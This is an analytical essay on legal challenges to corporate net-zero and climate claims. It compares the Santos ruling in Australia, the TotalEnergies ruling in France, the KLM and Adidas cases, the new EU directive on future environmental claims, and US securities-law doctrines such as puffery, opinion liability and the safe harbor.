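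A company can satisfy the rule more easily by hedging, because it then needs grounds only for the hedged statement. To say "We will sell hydrogen by 2035", it needs evidence of a plant, some customers and a way to deliver the gas. It needs much less to say "We could sell hydrogen by 2035 if a market develops". The leading case on climate targets, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026), depended heavily on which kind of statement the company had made.

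### What Santos announced

In December 2020, Santos, one of Australia's leading natural gas producers, told investors that it would cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% from 2019–20 levels by 2030 and reach net zero for both by 2040. It repeated the targets in a climate report in February 2021. Neither target covered emissions from customers burning its gas. According to the plaintiff, these were 28.6 million tonnes in 2019–20, almost four times the emissions from Santos's own operations.

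The plaintiff was the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a nonprofit that owns shares in Santos and presses high-emitting companies to cut their emissions. It sued Santos in 2021, seeking a declaration and an injunction but no damages. Justice Natalie Markovic heard the case in late 2024 and dismissed all of it on February 17, 2026. Her ruling followed a full trial, unlike most of the American rulings on climate pledges, and three people who had worked on the targets testified.

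The case centered on a chart that Santos called its net-zero roadmap. It showed emissions rising from 5.0 million tonnes a year to 5.9 million in 2025 as production grew. Santos assumed that emissions would then stay flat apart from its planned reductions. Those would come from capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, running equipment on electricity and hydrogen, and, after 2030, selling hydrogen made from natural gas.

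Hydrogen sales were the largest item, at 2.5 million tonnes a year. These were emissions that Santos's customers, rather than Santos itself, would avoid if hydrogen replaced about 30% of the natural gas, by volume, in eastern Australia's domestic market. ACCR argued that Santos could not reasonably assume it would acquire all of its customers' credits for the reduction.

ACCR claimed that Santos had no reasonable grounds for the targets and had left out important assumptions, that Santos's annual report misleadingly described natural gas as "clean energy", and that Santos could not produce the "zero-emissions" hydrogen it promised.

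### How Santos set its targets

ACCR had internal emails, draft board presentations and other evidence of a kind that no court got to weigh in the Coca-Cola and Tyson cases.

In May 2020 a slide for Santos's board forecast emissions of 6.0 million tonnes in 2030, and showed that further growth could raise them to 7.8 million. That August, staff were preparing new slides when the chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, had them hold emissions flat at 5.9 million tonnes from 2025. For a few hours on August 11, the draft showed production growing by 3% a year with no increase in emissions. Gallagher fixed that at 10:20 that night with a note on the slide: "Assume 120 mmboe from 2025 onwards ie Flat!" (The abbreviation stands for million barrels of oil equivalent, a measure that combines oil and gas.)

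Santos's planning team had instead forecast that production would fall to about 104 million barrels by 2030. After some adjustments, those barrels alone accounted for 5.9 million tonnes of emissions. Gallagher's version therefore implied about 16 million more barrels with no additional emissions. Ying Luo, the engineer who compiled the slides, told a colleague that the flat emissions had "effectively no basis".

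Markovic nevertheless found the assumption reasonable, because Santos could choose which fields to develop. The company's own spreadsheets showed that existing projects emitted roughly 52,000 to 55,000 tonnes per million barrels, while possible new ones would emit only 27,000 to 36,000. She took Luo's email to mean that the planning team had no data reflecting the new assumption. She also thought executives were entitled to depart from the team's forecasts, which listed options rather than decisions.

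The figures suggest that Santos could have kept its emissions flat. Producing 120 million barrels with 5.9 million tonnes of emissions works out at about 49,000 tonnes per million barrels. At the midpoint of each range, Santos would have needed to get roughly a fifth of its production from the cleaner fields. Simply adding those fields to the 104 million barrels would have raised emissions by about half a million tonnes, so Santos would also have had to replace some of its dirtier production. Luo accepted in cross-examination that no analysis supported the numbers on the slide.

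Gallagher, who set the numbers, did not testify. ACCR asked the judge to infer that his evidence would not have helped Santos. She declined because other executives had explained the decision and his instructions were in the emails. This seems legally fair, since companies can choose their own witnesses, but Gallagher never had to explain the numbers under oath.

Santos also seems to have worked quickly. Professor Collis, an expert on corporate strategy, told the court that a thorough strategy review usually takes at least four or five months and should rest on data and outside validation. Work on the 2040 roadmap began after a meeting on September 18, 2020, and Santos announced the roadmap less than eleven weeks later. But Markovic treated the targets as the result of work on cleaner energy that had begun in 2016. She also relied on Collis's evidence that any target so far ahead depends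 on assumptions about markets, technology and government policy that nobody can verify.

A poor process would not have been enough to defeat the company's defense anyway. Markovic quoted an earlier ruling that a statement can have reasonable grounds even if the process behind it was unreasonable, or lack them despite a reasonable process. This rule is logical, but it reduces the incentive to do the analysis first. A company that picks a number in a hurry may be able to defend it years later if its managers happened to know enough at the time.

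Brett Woods, the executive who oversaw the carbon-capture projects, also said Santos could buy offsets if the projects fell short. He understood offsets to cost about A$5–10 a tonne in 2020. At that price, covering a shortfall of two million tonnes a year would cost A$10–20 million annually. If courts accept cheap offsets as grounds for a net-zero target, almost any large company could support one without a workable plan to cut its own emissions.

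### How investors would have read the claims

Santos argued that its targets were not claims about the future, because it had said only that it had set a target and had a strategy for pursuing it. At most, it argued, this was a statement of what it intended at the time. American companies tend to argue the opposite, that a target concerns only the future, because American law is more forgiving of claims about the future. Australian law requires reasonable grounds for such claims. Markovic held that the targets did concern the future, but she doubted that the question mattered, because Santos accepted that it had implied it had reasonable grounds.

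The more important question was what investors thought Santos was promising. The company had 127,809 shareholders in January 2021. About 80% of them held fewer than 5,000 shares each, while 284 large holders owned 77% of the company. Santos wanted the judge, Markovic, to assume a fairly knowledgeable reader, while ACCR wanted her to assume a much more varied group. She took a position between the two, assuming investors who were interested in climate change to varying degrees and had no scientific training. But she also assumed they knew that a gas company's long-term goals could change, and that it might reach them in several ways.

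At the investor day, Gallagher called the plan "realistic" and "doable". In its reports, Santos called the roadmap "clear and credible" and the pathway "tangible". ACCR argued that Santos was using this language to tell investors to trust its targets more than those of its competitors. Markovic agreed that the language was emphatic, but thought Santos was only saying that the plan had a real possibility of success if markets and regulations developed in certain ways. The roadmap suggested some uncertainty. The bars on its chart were paler for later years, and Santos described the expansion of carbon storage as a "potential scale up" at one site or another.

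Markovic treated Santos's 2040 target as a prediction of what the company could do if markets, technologies and regulations developed as it expected. Reasonable grounds do not require complete certainty, according to HFW's *It ain't easy proving greenwashing*. Markovic also found that investors would not think Santos had done detailed economic or market analysis. The reviewers of JBS's advertising had taken nearly the opposite view of a similar pledge, which they thought implied a documented and evaluated plan.

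This reading made the rest of ACCR's case very hard to win. ACCR argued, for example, that Santos should have estimated the size of the hydrogen market in 2040 and the competition it would face. That would be a strong objection if Santos had said it would sell a certain amount of hydrogen, but it is much weaker because Santos, on this reading, said only that it might sell some if enough people wanted it. According to the climate news outlet Drilled, the judge accepted that Santos could include hydrogen in the roadmap even though moving it to customers might cost "potentially trillions of dollars", because the company knew about the problem and was still working on it.

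ACCR's claims about Santos's products also failed. Markovic held that "clean" in the annual report meant that natural gas is cleaner than coal and diesel, and the report did discuss customers switching from those fuels.

Her reasoning about "zero-emissions hydrogen" is less convincing. Santos planned to make *blue hydrogen*, which is made from natural gas while capturing most of the resulting carbon dioxide. In an early study, a consultant forecast that a plant at Santos's Moomba site would still emit 600,000 tonnes a year after capture. Santos said it would capture or offset what it could not avoid, and that the industry used "zero-emissions" and "clean" interchangeably for this kind of hydrogen. Markovic agreed, but one of the experts she relied on had co-written a 2021 article that called such hydrogen "low emissions, not zero emissions". She had also just found that the investors were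 not precisely familiar with these technologies, so it is hard to see why they would have known what the industry meant.

That tension did not decide the case by itself. ACCR had to show an actual probability that the product claims would mislead the public, a higher bar than for the targets. It also lost its argument that Santos had wrongly left hydrogen production emissions out of its roadmap. The judge accepted that Santos had assumed it would capture or offset those emissions, and that their size was unknown because it had not yet chosen a plant design. *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, a summary by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, reports that she found none of the statements about the targets misleading.

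### Criticism and the abandoned appeal

The legal academic Rebekka Markey-Towler told Drilled that the judge seemed to have shifted the work of checking a claim onto investors, and had credited them with more specialist knowledge than the judge's own description of them allowed. Ella Vines, another academic, thought the ruling gave fossil fuel companies "a lot of latitude", but also said that courts would not punish companies for trying something new. Her second point matters because a company developing an unproven technology can't offer the same evidence as one buying ordinary solar panels.

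After the ruling, an Australian company that makes a claim about 2040 would still lose under the Consumer Law if it couldn't produce evidence from the time of the claim. Santos had years of internal work to draw on, which a company that announced a target after one meeting with its advertising agency would lack. A university article on the ruling quotes Dr Riona Moodley, a climate litigation expert, in its title, *Federal Court ruling in Santos case is ‘not carte blanche for greenwashing’* (Darnell, 2026).

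ACCR appealed in March 2026 (Williamson, 2026, *ACCR appeals Federal Court's Santos decision*). Announcing the appeal, ACCR (2026) argued that the judgment set the standard for climate commitments "well below market and investor expectations". But on August 26 the two sides agreed to end the appeal. In its statement that day, ACCR (2026) called this a pragmatic decision and gave few reasons. Markovic had ordered ACCR to pay Santos's legal costs, and the prospect of paying for an appeal as well may have played a part.

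The ruling therefore stands, but no appeal court has reviewed it. The parties never disputed the reasonable-grounds rule, and another judge could apply it and still decide that the company promised investors more than a possibility by using the words "clear and credible".

### TotalEnergies and the word "ambition"

Four months before the Santos ruling, a French court found some of the oil company TotalEnergies' net-zero claims misleading. In May 2021 the French company, then called Total, took its current name and ran a large campaign about its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society", and to be a major player in the energy transition. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and the nonprofit Notre Affaire à Tous sued in March 2022. The Paris Judicial Court (2025) ruled on October 23, 2025, after both sides had submitted their evidence, so this too was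 a ruling on whether the claims were misleading, not just on whether the case could proceed.

TotalEnergies argued that an "ambition" is a wish, and therefore not a commitment covered by the French Consumer Code. The court disagreed, saying that "ambition" and "commitment" refer to "the same reality" for a consumer, and that the company had clearly said it was committed to helping the environment. The judges cited no survey of how French consumers understand the two words. They relied on their own reading, as the New York judge did when he thought JBS's "ambition" was not a promise.

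TotalEnergies protected most of the campaign with a different argument. It argued that 38 of the 44 challenged communications fell outside the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the French rules implement. The directive covers only communications directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, not those with mainly other purposes, such as an annual report for investors.

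The court went through them individually:

| What the court found | Communications |
|---|---|
| Did not contain the claims that the nonprofits objected to | 24 |
| Contained them, but had no direct link to selling a product | 17 |
| Contained them, had such a link, and misled consumers | 3 |
| Total | 44 |

TotalEnergies won on most of the communications without the court having to decide whether they were accurate, but it lost on all three that both contained the claims and helped to sell something.

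All three had appeared on totalenergies.fr, the site where the company sells electricity and gas to French households. One was on a page headed "The 5 good reasons to choose us", which invited readers to sign up by phone. Another, which described the group's new name and climate ambition, appeared above offers such as charging a car at home with green electricity. By contrast, the court treated a manifesto on the corporate site, totalenergies.com, as information about the company's change of name and strategy, even though TotalEnergies had also promoted the manifesto in the press and on YouTube.

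The court accepted that a message on the corporate site could be commercial, and it judged each message by its content. But the results are sometimes hard to reconcile with how advertising works. The court treated a Facebook post about the company's investments in low-carbon energy as information, along with another that answered critics of its new oil projects. In *Kasky*, California's highest court had treated Nike's replies to its critics as commercial speech. A French household that saw the Facebook posts and later chose TotalEnergies could have been influenced by messages that the court placed outside consumer law. The distinction resembles the one in New York City's suit against Exxon, where green advertisements failed to support a claim because they did not mention gasoline.

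### Why the three statements misled consumers

TotalEnergies said that no law or scientific consensus required it to stop investing in oil and gas, and that it had its own realistic path to carbon neutrality, which independent experts had checked. The court declined to decide whether that path would work and considered only what a consumer would think the company meant.

In the court's view, TotalEnergies had invoked the global goal of the Paris Agreement by linking carbon neutrality to the climate challenge and adding "together with society". The judges then looked at what scientific and international bodies said that goal required. The International Energy Agency's 2021 scenario for net zero by 2050 included no investment in new oil and gas fields beyond projects already approved. The company was planning new fields and expected its total energy production, including oil and gas, to grow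 by 4% a year between 2023 and 2030.

TotalEnergies had not told customers that it was following its own scenario, in which it kept investing in oil and gas. The court concluded that customers would wrongly believe that buying from the company helped build a low-carbon economy along the lines scientists recommended. The company's message was essentially a half-truth. If it had explained on the same page that its path to carbon neutrality included new oil and gas fields, it would have largely met the court's main objection, though the explanation would have made its electricity less appealing to customers.

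TotalEnergies also argued that its climate claims did not affect what people bought, and submitted a survey in which French consumers said that price was decisive in choosing energy. The court thought that price still mattered most but that consumers increasingly considered the environment too, and found that the claims had "manifestly" altered their behavior. It cited little evidence that the effect was manifest. An American court that applied the materiality requirement strictly might well have ended the case on this point.

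The remedies were small for a company of this size. TotalEnergies had a month to remove the one statement that was still online, or it would have to pay €10,000 a day for up to 180 days. It also had to link to the decision on the home page of its customer site for 180 days, and pay each nonprofit €8,000, plus €15,000 in total toward their legal costs. The court refused the nonprofits' request that every future climate claim carry a warning about fossil fuels, and rejected their separate claims about natural gas and biofuels.

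### KLM and Adidas

Dutch and German courts had already held companies to a similar standard in advertising aimed at consumers. In *FossielVrij v. KLM* (2024), brought by a Dutch campaign group, the Amsterdam District Court examined 19 of the airline's statements and found 15 misleading. Some were vague claims about environmental benefits. Others exaggerated how much KLM could achieve with measures such as alternative fuels and tree planting, which only slightly reduce the harm from flying.

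The court held that KLM could still describe its ambitions for cutting emissions if it did so honestly and concretely. Because KLM had already dropped the statements, the court did not order it to publish a correction or to warn customers that flying is not sustainable. An American company might defend "a more sustainable future" as puffery, but the Amsterdam court counted the vagueness against KLM and expected the airline to explain what it meant.

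The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued Adidas over a statement on its website that the company would be climate neutral by 2050. In 2025 the regional court of Nuremberg-Fürth ruled against Adidas because readers could not tell how far it would get there by cutting emissions and how far by buying offsets. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 2024, in a case about the confectionery maker Katjes, that a company advertising itself as "climate neutral" must explain the term in the advertisement itself. The Adidas ruling applied much the same requirement to a promise about the future.

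Neither court had to judge whether the company's long-term plan would succeed. Adidas could have had an excellent plan and still lost, because its customers could not see what kind of plan it had. Santos's investors could at least see the main parts of its plan.

### The European rule on future claims

Directive 2024/825, which amends the directive that the Paris court applied, makes the plan itself part of the legal test. European Union countries have had to apply the new rules since September 27, 2026. A company that makes an environmental claim about its future performance, such as "net zero by 2040", must back it with clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments set out in a detailed and realistic plan. The plan must include measurable, dated targets and whatever else the company needs to carry it out, such as money. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and the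 company must make the findings available to consumers.

Suppose a supermarket advertises that it will be carbon neutral by 2040. Under the Australian rule, it could keep its calculations private until someone sued, and then produce them in court. Under the new European rule, the lack of a public plan would be a reason to find the claim misleading, even if the supermarket had a good unpublished plan. A plaintiff would also have much less need for discovery, which is more limited in most European countries than in the United States.

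The directive still has gaps. It covers only claims made to consumers in commercial communications, so most of TotalEnergies's campaign would probably have escaped it as well. It does not apply to statements that the law requires a company to make. A court must also find that the claim is likely to affect what consumers buy. And judges will have to decide what makes a plan "realistic". A plan that depends on technology nobody has yet built might pass if the expert thinks the technology is likely to arrive, so much will depend on who the experts are and how willing they are to reject the plans of companies that hire them.

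By early December 2026 the rules had applied for little more than two months, which is less time than a contested case usually takes. But the Paris court had already used the directive before the rules applied. It noted that national courts should avoid reading existing law in a way that would seriously undermine a directive that is about to apply. It also adopted the directive's explanation of the problem, which is that such claims make consumers think they are contributing to a low-carbon economy by buying a company's products. TotalEnergies had cited the directive in its defense, because it appears to let companies speak of carbon neutrality on their own scale if they can support the claim. A future defendant could still make that argument, but the court would then have to examine the plan.

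Canada took a similar approach in June 2024, when its Competition Act began requiring companies to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their business using an "internationally recognized methodology". Companies complained that nobody knew which methods qualified, and the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, took its climate material off its website. Parliament later dropped the requirement for a recognized methodology but kept the basic duty to substantiate claims. The episode gives some support to the worry that strict rules make companies say less, though taking down the material does not show whether the Alliance's claims were sound.

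### Why Santos won and TotalEnergies partly lost

Both companies promised net zero while planning to produce more fossil fuel, and both linked the promise to the Paris Agreement. Santos told the stock exchange that its targets would support Australia's commitment under the Agreement.

The audience probably explains most of the difference. Markovic assumed that Santos's investors knew a 20-year plan would change, and interpreted its claims accordingly. The Paris court considered a household choosing an electricity supplier, which had no reason to think about the company's investment scenarios. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court of Australia dismisses landmark greenwashing case against Santos* notes that similar statements could still mislead a less sophisticated audience. In France, the audience also determined whether the law applied, so TotalEnergies would probably have won completely if it had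 kept its climate ambition off the site where it sold electricity.

Disclosure also helped Santos, which had said in its climate report that emissions would rise until 2025 and had shown in its roadmap which projects would have to succeed. TotalEnergies had published climate reports too, but it did not explain on its customer pages that its path to carbon neutrality involved continued investment in oil and gas. Customers cannot learn the rest of a plan from a few true examples of progress, and the court found one of the three statements misleading even though it listed wind, biogas and hydrogen projects.

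The legal test matters less than it first appears to. The Australian rule, which makes a company justify its forecast, is less tough than it sounds, because a company with experienced managers and many internal studies can often do so, particularly if the court reads the forecast as conditional. The Paris court would not consider whether TotalEnergies's forecast was sound, so the company might have had reasonable grounds for its scenario and still lost because of what it had not told its customers.

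Having less to prove also helped the French nonprofits. They only had to show that what TotalEnergies' advertising suggested didn't match what the company openly said it was doing, whereas ACCR had to persuade a judge that experienced gas executives were wrong to think they could find cleaner fields or sell hydrogen in the 2030s.

This makes the Santos ruling a weak precedent for consumer advertising, even in Australia. In *When greenwashing claims fail*, Bettle calls the court's approach relatively conservative and warns British businesses not to relax because of it. A company could win a case over a hedged roadmap it showed investors, yet lose one for shortening that roadmap to "net zero by 2040" on its customers' gas bills.

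## Statements to investors: materiality, opinion and the safe harbor

Australian law required Santos to have reasonable grounds for its targets. An American investor suing over the same targets would usually have to show that Santos's executives knew they were false or misleading. Even that might not be enough if the company had published suitable warnings alongside the targets.

American companies have three main protections in these suits. Judges treat vague statements as immaterial, an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out wrong, and Congress created a safe harbor for statements about the future.

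### What an investor has to plead

An investor suing under Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 must plead a material misstatement, reliance and a resulting loss. The investor must also plead *scienter*, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about doing so. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), a ruling about the wood-pellet company Enviva, calls this a "heavy pleading burden".

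The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made such claims harder to plead. The complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misleads, and give detailed facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The judge therefore weighs these competing explanations before the investor has seen the company's internal documents.

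This is a serious obstacle in a net-zero case. Suppose a company announces a 2040 target and admits three years later that it never budgeted for the target. Its executives may have lied, or they may have assumed the money would become available. Unless the investor has evidence against the second explanation, a judge could easily find it more convincing.

To have a claim under Rule 10b-5, the investor must also have lost money, even if the company's target was dishonest. When a company drops its target, its share price may not change, or may even rise if shareholders would rather have the money than see it spent on the target.

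### General statements about values

The Supreme Court first applied the total-mix test of materiality to shareholder votes in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, then extended it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A statement can fail the test because it is too vague to inform investors or because they already know the truth.

Appeals courts usually find general statements about ethics and compliance too vague to be material. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the health insurer Cigna after regulators stopped it from enrolling new members in some of its Medicare plans. Cigna had said that it had policies for complying with the rules and would devote significant resources to doing so. The Second Circuit called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics a "textbook example of puffery". It also found the statements in Cigna's annual reports too generic, partly because Cigna had described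 how complicated and numerous the rules were.

*Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) concerned an ethics code that the company had promoted after an earlier scandal, before its chief executive resigned over violations of the code. The Ninth Circuit held that a code sets out how employees should behave and does not guarantee that they will. The court reasoned that otherwise almost any corporate misconduct could become securities fraud, because the SEC expects public companies to disclose their ethics codes or explain why they have none.

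A federal judge in New Jersey raised a similar concern in 2025 when she dismissed investors' claims against a drug discovery company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exscientia Wins Dismissal of Investor Suit Over CEO Misconduct* (2025). The investors had argued that the company's code of conduct misled them because the company did not disclose alleged sexual misconduct by its chief executive.

These rulings help a company that says it "cares about the climate" much more than one that says it will cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 30% by 2030, because the emissions target is specific enough to check. To defend a target like that, a company would probably rely on the safe harbor.

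The company's conduct also has to conflict with what it said. A former employee of the scientific publisher Elsevier alleged that it had misled shareholders, among others, by signing the Climate Pledge, which supports global efforts to reach net zero before 2050, while publishing journals on petroleum exploration and providing data services that fossil fuel companies used. A Massachusetts federal court dismissed his federal claims with prejudice in October 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Lyall v. Elsevier Inc*. The alleged conflict was fairly weak, since a publisher can reduce its own emissions and still publish research on oil.

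### Enviva's wood pellets

The main environmental example is *Fanucchi v. Enviva*, originally filed in 2022 by another investor, David Fagen. Enviva made wood pellets for power stations to burn instead of coal and promoted itself as an investment for people who cared about the environment. In October 2022, Blue Orca, an investment firm betting that Enviva's share price would fall, accused it of "textbook greenwashing". The shares fell 13% that day.

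Judge Deborah Chasanow dismissed the claims against Enviva's officers and the banks that had underwritten its share offering in July 2024. The claims against Enviva itself were on hold because the company had filed for bankruptcy, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Fanucchi v. Enviva Inc* records. Chasanow divided the officers' statements into five categories:

| Subject of the statements | Why the claim failed |
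|---|---|
| Making pellets only from low-value wood | Immaterial, because Enviva had disclosed that it used some whole trees |
| Lower emissions than fossil fuels | The investor did not answer the officers' argument |
| Support for forest growth | The investor did not answer the officers' arguments |
| Commitment to sustainability | Puffery |
| Certifications that annual reports were accurate | The investor did not answer the officers' argument |

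The ruling is therefore a narrower precedent than the dismissal of all five categories might suggest. Chasanow did not decide, for example, whether burning pellets produces more emissions than burning coal, or whether investors would care.

Chasanow did decide that the statements about sustainability were puffery. Enviva's chief executive, John Keppler, had called sustainability "the foundation of our business". She thought investors could learn from this only that Enviva considered sustainability important. Keppler had not said how far the company had met its commitment or guaranteed any specific steps.

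The statements about wood were much more concrete. Don Calloway, another executive, told CBS News in 2022 that Enviva used "tops" and "limbs" rather than tree trunks. But the company had said on its website in 2019 that it sometimes used whole trees, and in a 2020 white paper that it used whole trees unsuitable for sawmills. Chasanow held that even if the executives had lied, the lie was immaterial because investors already had the truth.

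The investor argued that the share price would not have fallen if people had already known. Chasanow considered this irrelevant to what a reasonable investor knew. That seems too dismissive, because a fall after an accusation is some evidence that the accusation was new to investors. The evidence isn't conclusive here, though, because Blue Orca had also accused Enviva of relying on clear-cut forests, which could have contributed to the fall.

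Companies would have more trouble using this defense against consumers, because few people would expect a shopper to read a white paper before buying fish sticks, though an investor may be expected to read one before buying shares.

### Why the evidence of knowledge failed

Chasanow also held that the Section 10(b) claims would have failed even if some of the statements were false, because the investor had not adequately alleged scienter. The investor relied on accounts from former employees. One, a maintenance manager, said Keppler must have known about the whole trees because Keppler had visited a plant where their leaves and limbs lay on the ground. But the manager was five levels below Keppler, and the complaint did not say the two had ever spoken.

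A finance manager gave potentially stronger evidence. He said that senior executives had voted at a 2022 meeting to stop saying publicly that Enviva did not use whole trees, and that the company's leaders had overruled them. But the complaint did not say that he had attended the meeting or discussed it with anyone who had. The minutes could have shown whether this happened, but an investor normally can't demand them until the case reaches discovery.

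Chasanow found it more plausible that the executives simply disagreed with the investor about whether the business was sustainable. Such a disagreement explains their claims about emissions fairly well, because the benefits of burning wood are disputed. It explains Calloway's remark less well, because whether a company uses tree trunks is a question of fact.

The investor also sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files when it offers securities to the public. Section 11 does not require scienter, but he had not shown that his shares came from the offering in question. Chasanow added that the statements were not actionable anyway. For instance, Enviva had said that it required landowners to commit to replanting. The investor did not dispute this and questioned only whether Enviva enforced the commitment.

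She called these statements puffery, but that label seems wrong for a requirement that anyone with access to the contracts could check. Her better reason was that the statement was true. An investor could still argue that it was a half-truth, because readers would probably assume that Enviva took action when landowners broke their promise.

### "We believe we can reach net zero by 2040"

Companies can also say they believe they can achieve a target. The leading case on such *opinion statements* is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

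The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability in three circumstances, and each would apply differently to a company that says, "We believe we can reach net zero by 2040."

**The company does not hold the belief.** If the executives who approved the sentence had privately concluded that 2040 was impossible, they misstated their own opinion. The reasoning is close to that in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, and the claim is just as hard to prove without internal documents.

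**The opinion contains a false fact.** The sentence above states no obvious fact other than the belief itself. But if the company added, "because we have already bought enough renewable electricity for all our factories," and had not bought it, investors could sue over that part even if the executives sincerely believed in the target.

**The company leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion.** The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect some legal inquiry behind that statement. They might also expect a company that says it believes it can reach net zero to have measured its emissions and estimated the cost of cutting them. JBS announced its target before it had finished measuring its emissions, so an unqualified statement of belief at that point might have misled investors.

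The Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that weighs against their opinion. One engineer's doubts would probably not make the sentence misleading, especially if most of the company's engineers disagreed. Investors also have to take nearby hedges into account. To plead this kind of omission, they must identify particular facts about what the company did or did not know, which Justice Elena Kagan called "no small task".

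This third kind of liability resembles the Australian requirement of reasonable grounds, but an American company does not have to produce its evidence first. *Omnicare* was decided under Section 11, but several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5, where the investor must also show scienter.

### The safe harbor

The 1995 Act protects companies from private securities suits over *forward-looking statements*. These include financial projections and management's "plans and objectives" for future operations, so most emissions targets should qualify.

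A company can use the safe harbor if it labels the statement as forward-looking and includes *meaningful cautionary statements* that identify important reasons why the result might differ, or if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Proof of recklessness does not meet this standard, though it is enough for other claims under Rule 10b-5. The Act separately protects forward-looking statements that are immaterial, which can lead a court to consider again whether the statement is puffery.

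Because only one condition has to be met, a company can win even if its warnings are poor. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), American Express had predicted that losses on some of its risky bonds would fall, but they rose sharply. The Second Circuit thought the company's warnings were too vague to be meaningful, but American Express still won because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew the prediction was false.

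Most appeals courts that have considered the question treat meaningful warnings as enough for protection, whatever the speaker knew. This is troubling because a company could announce a target it expected to miss and still be protected, provided that it listed the right risks. But a warning is not meaningful if it misleads people about what has already happened. In a 2015 case about the electronics company Harman, the D.C. Circuit held that warnings of possible trouble did not protect the company when the trouble had allegedly begun.

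A company with a net-zero target would therefore do better to warn that the target depends on carbon-capture equipment nobody has yet built at the necessary size, and that it expects to use offsets for a third of its emissions. It would gain little from saying only that "circumstances may change". The specific warning would also answer much of Judge Becker's criticism of Tyson, whose advertising had not mentioned the limits of current technology.

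The safe harbor does not cover statements of present or past fact, such as "we have cut our emissions by 20%". A sentence like "we are on track for net zero by 2040" is harder to classify. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbor covered Tesla's statements that it was on track to produce 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. The court reasoned that any goal implies the speaker thinks it is achievable in current circumstances, so if investors could sue over that implication as a present fact, the safe harbor would protect almost nothing.

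That reasoning is a major obstacle to using the Coca-Cola argument against a company's statements to investors. The D.C. Court of Appeals treated a target as implying a present intention to pursue it. A court that followed *Wochos* might decline to consider that implication separately from the target, and the investor would then have to overcome the safe harbor.

The safe harbor also excludes statements made in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public, in a tender offer, when a buyer offers to purchase shareholders' stock, and in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. It applies only if the company was already subject to the SEC's reporting requirements when it made the statement, and it does not prevent the SEC from suing. *Omnicare* is therefore likely to matter most in an initial public offering, where a company that says it "believes"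 in its target has no statutory safe harbor.

### Exxon's cost of carbon

In *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil*, a pension fund's claim about a specific number survived the motion to dismiss. Exxon had published two reports in March 2014 after shareholders raised concerns about how climate policy might affect its business. It said it evaluated investments using a *proxy cost of carbon*, an assumed cost per ton that stood in for future climate policies. One of the reports put this cost at about $60 in 2030 and $80 in 2040.

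The fund alleged that Exxon had actually used $40 a ton, or in some evaluations no carbon cost. The difference could matter to investors because a project that emitted a million tons a year would appear to cost $20 million a year less at $40 than at $60.

Judge Ed Kinkeade let most of the case proceed in August 2018. He found that the fund had adequately alleged material misstatements about the carbon costs, as The D&O Diary's *Dismissal Motion Denied ExxonMobil Climate Change Related Securities Suit* (2018) reports. The fund only had to compare the number Exxon gave the public with the one it allegedly used internally, not prove that Exxon cared too little about climate change.

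The fund also had documents that an investor would not normally see so early in a case. A lawyer in the New York attorney general's office, which had been investigating Exxon, had attached internal company documents to a court filing. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018), Kinkeade disregarded the lawyer's conclusions but considered the documents. Enviva's investor, by contrast, had only former employees' accounts of what executives must have known.

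The allegation looked weaker after the New York attorney general's office took its own suit over the carbon costs to trial. A New York judge ruled for Exxon in December 2019. He accepted that the company had used two figures for different purposes, one to forecast energy demand and the other to estimate the carbon costs that particular projects might incur. He found that the state had not proved that Exxon misled any reasonable investor, even though the main state law in the case did not require it to prove intent. Kinkeade nevertheless declined in 2022 to reconsider his ruling that the fund's allegations were adequate.

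### Whether a general statement can move a share price

The fund next had to persuade Kinkeade to let it represent other shareholders. The difficulty was proving that they had relied on the company's statements, since thousands of shareholders can't each testify about which report they read. Under *Basic*, a court can presume that people who buy shares at the market price rely on the company's public statements, because an efficient market reflects those statements in the price. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statements had no effect on the price.

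*Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) concerned how to judge whether very general statements affected a company's share price. Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling clients an investment without telling them that a hedge fund had helped choose its contents and was betting against it. Goldman's shares fell sharply.

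The shareholders argued that the general statements had kept the stock price from falling to where it would have been if investors had known about the conflicts, not that they had pushed it up. Lawyers call this theory *inflation maintenance*. Plaintiffs who use it usually infer the effect of the original statement from how far the price falls when the truth comes out.

The Supreme Court held that judges should consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the stock price. If a company says it has faith in its business model and later reports poor earnings, the price may fall because of the earnings. The fall is then weak evidence that the earlier statement had raised the price. The Court did not rule out claims over generic statements, and the company must still persuade the judge that they had no effect on the price.

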